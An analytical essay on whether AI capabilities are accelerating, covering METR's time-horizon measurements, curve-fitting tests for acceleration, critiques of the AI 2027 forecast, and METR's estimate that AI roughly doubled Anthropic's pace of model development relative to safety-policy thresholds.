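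METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR estimated that each further one percent reduction took people about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

Six AI models then tried to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 to spend per attempt. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, although its time horizon on METR's ordinary tasks is more than three hours. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. This measure captures partial progress and has no longest task to cap the results, but so far it has been applied to only one contest, in which people had already spent two years improving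 the entries.

METR also extended its original approach. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November on publicly available models. They also wrote in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgment than at coding.

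In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised claims about AI progress, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

These tasks are hard to fit into a time horizon. When a model fails every attempt at a kind of work, the results don't show whether it is close to succeeding or years away. And when an expert has to judge whether an attempt succeeded, METR can't run and score thousands of attempts automatically, as it does with its software tasks.

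## Has progress accelerated, and how would one tell?

METR's time horizon has doubled faster since 2024 than over the whole period since 2019, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the start date. A better test of acceleration is to fit a steady trend and other curves, then see which best predicts results that weren't used to fit them.

### How to test for acceleration

A closer fit alone doesn't show that progress has accelerated. Two line segments that meet at a break will nearly always fit slightly better than one straight line, because they can follow some of the noise as well as the trend.

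Trying several dates for the break makes a false finding more likely. Suppose that progress is steady and that, at any given date, noise has a 5 percent chance of producing a convincing break. Someone who tries 12 dates and keeps the best would find a convincing break 46 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹²) if the dates gave independent results. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5 percent.

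One remedy is to penalise flexibility. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) gives each curve the score

BIC = n ln(E/n) + k ln n,

where n is the number of data points, E is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of values the curve can adjust. The lowest score wins. A break adds two adjustable values, its date and the new slope. For the 18 models that have held the ECI record from GPT-4 onwards, a break would have to cut E by more than 27 percent to be worth adding.

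Another remedy is to hold back some of the data. Researchers fit each curve to the results up to a certain date, use it to predict the next few months and measure how wrong it was. Then they move the date forward to include the next model and repeat. A curve that mostly fits noise will predict badly.

### Four measures of capability

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies both remedies to four measures. They are the ECI, METR's 50 percent time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch took the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on that measure means a constant doubling time. It compared eight curves, in which t is time and the other letters are values to fit:

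| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| One line | a + bt | A constant rate |
| Two separate lines | one for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump and a change of rate |
| One line with an optional break | BIC decides whether to add the break | At most one change of rate |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) | A rate that rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises by the same amount every year |
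| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A rate that keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A rate that grows faster and faster |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at time t₀ |

Epoch decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by how well they predicted the next six months. It also repeated the analysis on four versions of the data, and the main conclusions held in all four. One version filled in the days between record-setting models so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

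The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted them best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves also did well, so the study doesn't establish what kind of acceleration it was. This matters a great deal for forecasts, because two lines imply that progress sped up once, while a quadratic implies that it is still speeding up.

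Holding back data doesn't completely remove hindsight. Epoch drew up its list of curves in 2026, when everyone knew how well reasoning models had done. Its earliest test on the ECI used data up to June 2024, and nobody forecasting then would have fitted a separate trend line for a kind of model that didn't exist yet.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a real break in the trend.

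The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can use those checks in training. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. The agreement between the measures is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon could come from a shared measurement problem. If companies had started to train harder on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, both measures would have accelerated at the same time.

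### When did progress speed up?

Reasoning models may not have caused the whole acceleration, even though their ECI slope is 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Non-reasoning models seem to have sped up too, at about the time reasoning models appeared. In Epoch AI's data, the best non-reasoning models gained about 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. From then until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, they gained about 11 points a year, or between 7 and 14 given the uncertainty in GPT-4.5's score.

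One possible explanation is that companies changed several things at once. Epoch notes that companies also began using much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and more computation for each answer. More reinforcement learning could have helped models that don't reason at length.

Two other estimates date the break to April 2024, before the first reasoning models came out that September. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the ECI began rising 90 percent faster in April, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40 percent faster in October. Ho and colleagues found that progress on their scale went from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year at the April break.

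The April date may be an artifact of the fitting method. If the two line segments have to meet, they can't represent a sudden jump, so the bend has to come before the jump. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini was about 4 points above the best non-reasoning model of that month, and reasoning models then gained 8 points a year more than the others. At that rate, a 4-point gap takes half a year to open, so the two lines would cross in March if extended backwards. A break in April is therefore compatible with a jump in September.

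Ho and colleagues also tested how soon their method would detect a future acceleration. They simulated data in which AI capabilities suddenly began to improve twice as fast, and ran their usual analysis on the resulting benchmark scores. With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. Going from half the usual noise to four times as much made detection take about four times as long. Whether progress sped up twofold or eightfold made little difference to the detection time.

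The drawback was that the method reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time, on average, when the invented data contained none. If we thought there was a one in five chance that progress had recently doubled in speed, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 40 percent, even if the method never missed a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. They found a 1.95-fold speed-up in the real data, just short of the twofold threshold they had set for an alarm.

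### Could the reasoning wave flatten?

None of Epoch's eight curves levels off, but Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the last of which came out in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, was 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth was already slowing when the last model came out.

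Horizons have since exceeded the ceiling implied by this simple S-curve. A curve of this type reaches half its final height at its inflection point. The best horizons at that point, in mid-2025, were about two hours on METR's original tasks, so the ceiling would be about four hours. METR's revised tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent, and the same increase would raise the ceiling to about six hours. METR estimates Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, and the lower end of the interval is 8.5 hours, still above that ceiling.

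The S-curve had looked good partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured errors. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they had chosen the S-curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR had minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. Without logarithms, errors on the longest horizons count most. Predicting 176 minutes for a model whose horizon is 160 gives a squared error of 256, while predicting 10 minutes for a model whose horizon is 1 gives 81, though the second prediction is ten times too high. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they tested the curves on the data they had fitted them to.

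Their main proposal is more interesting. They treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying model can do:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r).

Here h is the time horizon, b is the ability of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models that don't reason. The two γ's are constants, and b and r each follow their own S-curve. The researchers prove that multiplying several S-curves together can produce growth that looks roughly exponential as long as new S-curves keep starting. Growth levels off after the last one. Their fit puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. On this view, anyone who extends METR's trend is assuming another breakthrough as important as reasoning.

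It is too early to say whether this version is right. Its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, so results from earlier models can't show which is better, and METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. GPT-6 Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 and METR's finding in November that some capabilities were still growing exponentially both count against an early plateau. But neither measures the quantity that Ge and colleagues forecast.

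Continued growth wouldn't refute the general idea, because its supporters could attribute the growth to a third wave. To make the idea testable, they would have to say in advance what counts as a new breakthrough.

### One model above the trend

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, and Mythos Preview was well above the straight line through the company's earlier models. The size of the acceleration depended on where Anthropic put the break:

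| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3× |

Taken literally, the second row means that Anthropic made more than eight months of progress in two months. But moving the break by one model more than doubles the estimate, because a line that starts just before an unusually good model is fitted to almost no other data. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are about 8 points apart, or roughly six months of progress at the old rate.

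In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered four explanations, each of which implies something different about later models.

| Explanation | What later models should show |
|---|---|
| Chance, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals | A return to the old trend |
| An unusually large increase in training computation | A one-off gain, then roughly the old rate |
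| AI learning general skills for long tasks | Continued faster progress, especially on long tasks |
| AI making Anthropic's researchers about three times as fast | Continued faster progress |

Todd found the first two most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested to him that it was about five times as large. A company can't increase the size of its models that much every two months.

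There is also good evidence that Anthropic was catching up. Its Opus 4.6 had scored a point below an OpenAI model released on the same day. Outside estimates, which Todd thought were probably slightly too high, put Mythos at about 161 on Epoch's version of the index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 158.6 a month earlier, so Mythos, though a big jump for Anthropic, was at most an ordinary step ahead of the previous record.

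One of Todd's readers pointed out that the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's figures, so it isn't an independent measurement. It shows only how the result changes when we compare Mythos with every company's models instead of Anthropic's alone.

Todd also said that if Mythos was as far ahead as Anthropic's index suggested, its 80 percent time horizon should be about six hours. METR later estimated it at about four hours. He said he would also watch whether the next big releases were above the trend. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos, was back on the earlier trend in Anthropic's index. On Epoch's index, the frontier gained about 4 points between GPT-5.4 Pro in March and Claude Fable 5 in June, a rate of 15 points a year, which is hardly faster than before.

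In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's capabilities alone have advanced about twice as fast since November as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Zvi accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos and no change in the rate afterwards, but he thinks METR's data on unreleased models rule this out.

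Outsiders can't fully check the finding, because Anthropic redacted much of the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

### Doublings that take less and less time

If progress keeps accelerating, doubling times keep shrinking. Suppose that the time horizon takes 4 months to double and that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The doublings take 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. These times form the same kind of series as Achilles' catch-ups, so we can add up infinitely many of them:

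4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

After 40 months, the horizon would be infinite.

| Doublings | Growth in the horizon | Months, if each doubling takes 4 | Months, if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8× | 12 | 10.8 |
| 10 | about 1,000× | 40 | 26.1 |
| 20 | about 1 million× | 80 | 35.1 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion× | 160 | 39.4 |

After three doublings, the two curves are only five weeks apart, a gap that METR's measurements are far too noisy to detect. Yet one curve reaches infinity when the other reaches its tenth doubling. The date it reaches infinity is also very sensitive to how quickly the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling took 5 percent less time than the one before, the curve would reach infinity after 80 months. If each took 15 percent less, it would do so in under 27.

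Growth can be superexponential without ever becoming infinite. If the first doubling of capability took 4 months and later ones took a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on, the total time would increase without limit, so capability would never become infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point with differential equations. If an AI system's capability, A, grows at a rate proportional to A, growth is exponential. If the rate is proportional to a higher power of A, such as A², A becomes infinite on a particular date. But if the rate is proportional to A ln A, growth is faster than any exponential, yet A is finite at every date.

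Ord also objects that AI improves in discrete steps. A system has to help build its successor before the successor can help with the next one, and each round takes time. However large the improvements are, capability can't become infinite by a given date unless the length of each round approaches zero. In the series above, the 60th doubling takes about six hours, so a company would have to train and test new models faster than that to keep up.

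Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become literally infinite. If a model predicts infinite capability at some date, something it leaves out must limit growth by then. Before that date, the curve may still describe growth accurately, just as an exponential can describe the early part of an S-curve.

### The curve behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, with a model of when a company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extrapolated METR's 80 percent time horizon, starting at 15 minutes. The forecasters gave a little over 40 percent probability to a superexponential curve on which the first doubling took about 4.5 months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one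 before.

On that curve, the arrival date of a superhuman coder depends little on how capable it has to be. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, set the threshold at tasks that take a person 1.5 months. Eli Lifland set it at ten years, or 80 times as long. If a month is 167 working hours, the curve reaches the first threshold in about 29 months and the second in about 37. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, reaching them would take about 45 and 73 months.

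A computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the rate of shrinkage. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. The forecasters had also treated the 10 percent shrinkage as exactly known, though the result depends heavily on it.

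To show how little the data could settle, titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable values. Both fitted about equally well, but one implied an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The *AI 2027* team had also widely shared a graph that their model hadn't produced, so new results that fitted the graph were no evidence for the model. Lifland later agreed that the graph didn't represent the model.

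The authors paid titotal $500 for finding errors. Correcting these and other mistakes moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder, in this version of the model, from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability that it would arrive by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. The authors agreed that many curves fit the data, but argued that a flawed model was better than intuition alone.

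The forecasters replied to the nanosecond experiment that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a less capable AI should be further back on the same curve. This answers the objection in principle, but it requires the forecasters to know how far along the curve AI is now, which the data don't show.

In December 2025, they said they should have given more weight to superexponential growth. An AI that could do everything people can do, however long it takes them, might have an infinite time horizon. If AI can reach that point with a finite amount of computing, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that long tasks depend mainly on planning and correcting mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another. Extending the horizon from one year to two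 should therefore be easier than extending it from one minute to two.

The second argument is open to doubt. titotal thought that an amateur with tutorials might manage a week's work, while a year's work needs someone with real experience, and that AI has fewer examples of long projects to learn from. One of Todd's readers noted that a junior developer who can complete a task of several weeks alone can't necessarily lead a project lasting years.

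Even if the authors are right, the effect may not show up in the data yet. Lifland guessed that it would become substantial for tasks that take weeks to months. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt similarly thought a plain exponential still fitted well, and expected superexponential growth to make little difference before AI could do month-long tasks 80 percent of the time.

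### How the forecasts have done

The 80 percent horizon rose from 15 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in a little over 13 months. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the same increase took about 10 months, so actual progress was about three-quarters as fast. This may overstate the actual pace, because METR's change of tasks lengthened some horizons.

Greenblatt's August 2025 forecast was, if anything, too slow. He expected the 50 percent horizon to double about every 170 days. Starting from GPT-5, that would give about 10 hours by the time of Mythos. METR's estimate was at least 16 hours, but the interval around it includes 10, so his forecast could still have been right.

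Reaching a level early or late doesn't show whether doubling times are shrinking. For that, we need the time between successive levels:

| Model | Released or announced | 80% horizon | Average doubling time since previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 15 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25 minutes | 223 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 1 hour | 144 days |
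| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 4 hours | 31 days |

Four or five noisy horizons can't show that doubling times are steadily shrinking, even though this looks like superexponential growth. Adding Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a horizon of 27 minutes, breaks the pattern, because the doubling time then goes from 223 days to about 980, then to 63 and 31. The shortest doubling time also depends entirely on Mythos.

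People still disagree about whether AI progress is ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario or behind it. Zvi takes METR's November findings to mean that progress is several months ahead. Naam reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than the scenario predicted. Both could be right, since METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving, while Naam looked at how much of OpenAI's everyday work AI can do.

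## Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR thinks Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because the company's researchers use AI. The cause matters because it affects whether the faster pace will last. If a company sped up only by catching up with its rivals, it would soon return to its old pace. But if AI is making research faster, each model helps researchers build the next one sooner, and the acceleration could continue.

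### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how Anthropic develops its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the study's staffing at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

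Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on its headcount, training computation, algorithmic efficiency and spending on running AI agents. METR also read internal staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic turned down a few requests, and METR didn't have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising. Improvements get harder to find over time, and much of AI progress comes from adding computing power, so doubling the overall pace would have required some other input to grow remarkably fast.

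The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the company's models have gained about 29 points a year on it, up from 15. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering the rest of its evidence, METR estimated the pace at about twice the earlier one, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project held this view.

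The result depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's alternative methods gave speed-ups from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4-fold. Bot Mutiny describes two interpretations of that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later gains look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are misleading. I find it hard to choose between these, and the choice matters a lot, because a 1.4-fold speed-up is less than half the increase of a doubling.

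METR's estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. Anthropic may not have sped up as much on work that requires judgment. However, METR saw signs that Anthropic's index had sometimes understated how fast the models' real-world impact was growing.

### Models the public hasn't seen

Outsiders couldn't have made this estimate from released models alone, because those models also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. As a made-up example, suppose that a company's models normally gain 15 points a year. In one case, they jump by an extra 7.5 points in April 2026 and then return to the old rate. In the other, the rate doubles for good in October 2025. A model released in April 2026 would score the same in both cases, so later models are needed to tell a jump from a lasting acceleration.

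| Date | Points gained since October 2025, one jump | Points gained since October 2025, doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 15 | 15 |
| July 2026 | 18.75 | 22.5 |
| October 2026 | 22.5 | 30 |

In April, the two cases look the same. By October they are 7.5 points apart, or six months of progress at the old rate.

METR had scores for three recent unreleased models, which it called Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Adding new unreleased models also explains why METR's figure was higher than the one Anthropic had published shortly before. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, according to Infobae's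 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart in several ways, including one with only the public models. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fit the full data well. On this reading, METR is right that progress also sped up beyond the jump, but the lasting speedup is less than 1.9 times.

Unreleased models can also distort a trend if researchers date them differently from released ones. Suppose a company gains a steady 15 points a year and releases each model three months after training it. If a chart dates the public models by their release and the newest, unreleased one by the end of its training, the newest model appears three months early. The chart's final year then includes 15 months of progress and shows a gain of 18.75 points, which is 1.25 times the true rate. To avoid this, researchers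 have to use the same kind of date for every model.

### What caused the acceleration?

METR is confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic did use more compute than before, but in Ho and colleagues' formula, compute that grows fivefold every year adds the same amount of capability every year. More compute speeds up progress only if it grows by a larger factor each year than it used to. With their central estimates, compute would have had to grow more than a hundredfold a year to double the overall rate of progress by itself.

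Computing power may still have been important. METR's finding is only about training, and Anthropic also needs computing power to run experiments and the AI agents that help its researchers.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the speed of progress has risen from 1 to 2, 0.8 of the increase comes from AI and 0.2 from other causes. Without AI, the speed would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

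Other causes probably mattered more than AI in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it lasted. Ruling out other causes is reasonable, but it works only if investigators have considered every serious candidate. The timing gives some extra support for AI as the explanation, since METR found that AI's contribution had grown over the year.

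Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check the 80 percent figure. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who had the full evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

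Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement published by ETV Bharat, he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is plausible, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research would probably speed it up elsewhere. But with those details redacted, the evidence for an acceleration is much stronger than the public evidence for its cause.

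### Share of work, productivity and speed

Anthropic has published several other figures for how much AI helps it. Some are close to 1 and others are above 10, partly because they measure different things.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of the company's own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and said its own research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

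Anthropic also suggested that Mythos had made its employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI was as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood's author thought this very unlikely.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless argued that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he considered implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He stressed that some colleagues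 disagreed.

In one such model, if coding accounts for a share s of the value of research work, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8ˢ, or about 2.8 if s is a half. If half of that code is worthless, research output only doubles.

| Date | Anthropic's figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2026 | 8 times as much code | Amount of one kind of work |
| August 2026 | Claude "leads" 26% of AI R&D work | Share of work |
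| September 2026 | At least 1.5 times (Claude Opus 5.5 system card) | Speed of progress |
| Autumn 2026 | About 1.7 times (Claude Haiku 5.5 system card) | Speed of progress |
| October 2026 | About 12 times, by employees' own estimates | Individual productivity |

The 26 percent comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which was under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of the work Claude led. The estimate of 12 times comes mostly from informal polls on the company's Slack, which METR considered very weak evidence, according to Infobae.

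To see how the three kinds of figure fit together, suppose that AI takes over a share a of a research team's work. It needs no human time for that share, and the team spends the time it saves on the rest. The team then gets through

L = 1/(1 − a)

times as much work. But research also requires experiments, which use computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. Under this assumption, multiplying labour by L multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by only √L. And better algorithms are only part of what makes models improve. If they account for half of progress and training compute for the other half, the overall speed is

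(1 + √L)/2

times what it was.

| Share of work AI does alone | Labour | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01× | 1.01× | 1.00× |
| 26% | 1.35× | 1.16× | 1.08× |
| 50% | 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 75% | 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 89% | 9× | 3× | 2× |

So when AI's share rises from 1 to 26 percent, progress speeds up by only 8 percent. The last few tasks matter far more. Increasing the share from 75 to 89 percent raises the overall speed from 1.5 to 2.

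These figures don't contradict METR's estimate, because Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead. People told METR that AI was accelerating research mainly by assisting them rather than by contributing on its own. If AI helps a researcher do the other 74 percent faster, the index may not change.

Working backwards from METR's finding, Cotra estimated that doubling overall progress would require algorithmic progress to be two to three times as fast, and therefore labour to be four to nine times as fast. Because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner, she thought labour might need to be about 10 times as fast today, which she noted was close to the staff's estimate of 12.

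That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the simple formula above, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to a labour speed-up of about 2.6 to 25 times. Employees could have exaggerated fourfold and still been consistent with METR's estimate. Cotra also acknowledged that her figure was very uncertain.

Cotra compares a labour speed-up of 10 to giving each researcher ten days of working time for every calendar day. Having ten times as many researchers would usually help less, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. Its members have to coordinate, and some steps can't start until others have finished.

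### Safety thresholds based on speed

Anthropic uses the speed of its own progress to decide when it needs stronger safeguards. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to its research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs. By that point, according to Rodriguez, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

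The comparison has to be with a fixed period in the past. Suppose progress gets 1.4 times faster every year. A company that always compared this year with last year would get 1.4 each time and never reach a threshold of 2, even though after three years it would be progressing 2.7 times as fast as at the start.

Choosing the fixed period is harder. METR warns that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If a fairer baseline were 20 points a year instead of 15, a current rate of 29 would be only 1.45 times the baseline. Using the fastest sustained rate as the baseline reduces this problem, because a slow period can't lower it. But this still requires deciding how long fast progress must last to count as sustained, and when AI began to contribute much.

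The measured speedup also depends on whether progress is compared with the past or with what would happen without AI. Suppose good ideas become scarcer, so that progress without AI would fall from 15 points a year to 10. If AI doubles that to 20, the AI R&D uplift is 2, but progress is only 1.33 times as fast as it used to be. METR's central estimate has the opposite pattern, with progress twice as fast as before but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. A company near the threshold could reach different conclusions depending on which comparison it used.

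In August, Anthropic was close enough to the threshold for this sort of choice to matter. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company's public risk report described research as significantly faster with AI than without it, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating.

The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

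METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

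By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and hadn't seen the unredacted report.

Measurement error makes a threshold of 2 difficult to enforce. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is much wider than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so the data can't show whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold. If the company waited until the whole interval was above 2, it might act many months too late. A lower threshold for starting to prepare would help. So would having outsiders make the measurement, because a company that must slow down or spend more once it crosses a threshold has an incentive to conclude that it hasn't crossed it.

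### Can the loop sustain itself?

AI progress creates a feedback loop only if each new model speeds up research by more than enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next improvement. If Anthropic gave all its researchers a very useful tool that never improved, progress might double in speed once and then stay at that speed.

Suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months to build. The table shows how long later generations would take if each one speeds up research by a certain factor, while the work needed to build the next one also grows.

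| Research speed per generation | Work needed per generation | Months for four successive generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 2 times as much | 12, 16, 21, 28 |
| 2 times as fast | 2 times as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 times as fast | 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |

AI speeds up research in all three rows, but new generations arrive faster and faster only in the last row. There, each generation takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so even infinitely many would take only 48 months in total.

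Naam estimates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His argument that AI does much less in real work than benchmarks suggest relies mainly on data from OpenAI and Google. He says he used little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published any that is as detailed. METR's investigation therefore provides some of the missing evidence, but he can't check how large the difference is because of the redactions.

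Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, and her naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year. Zvi also says simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

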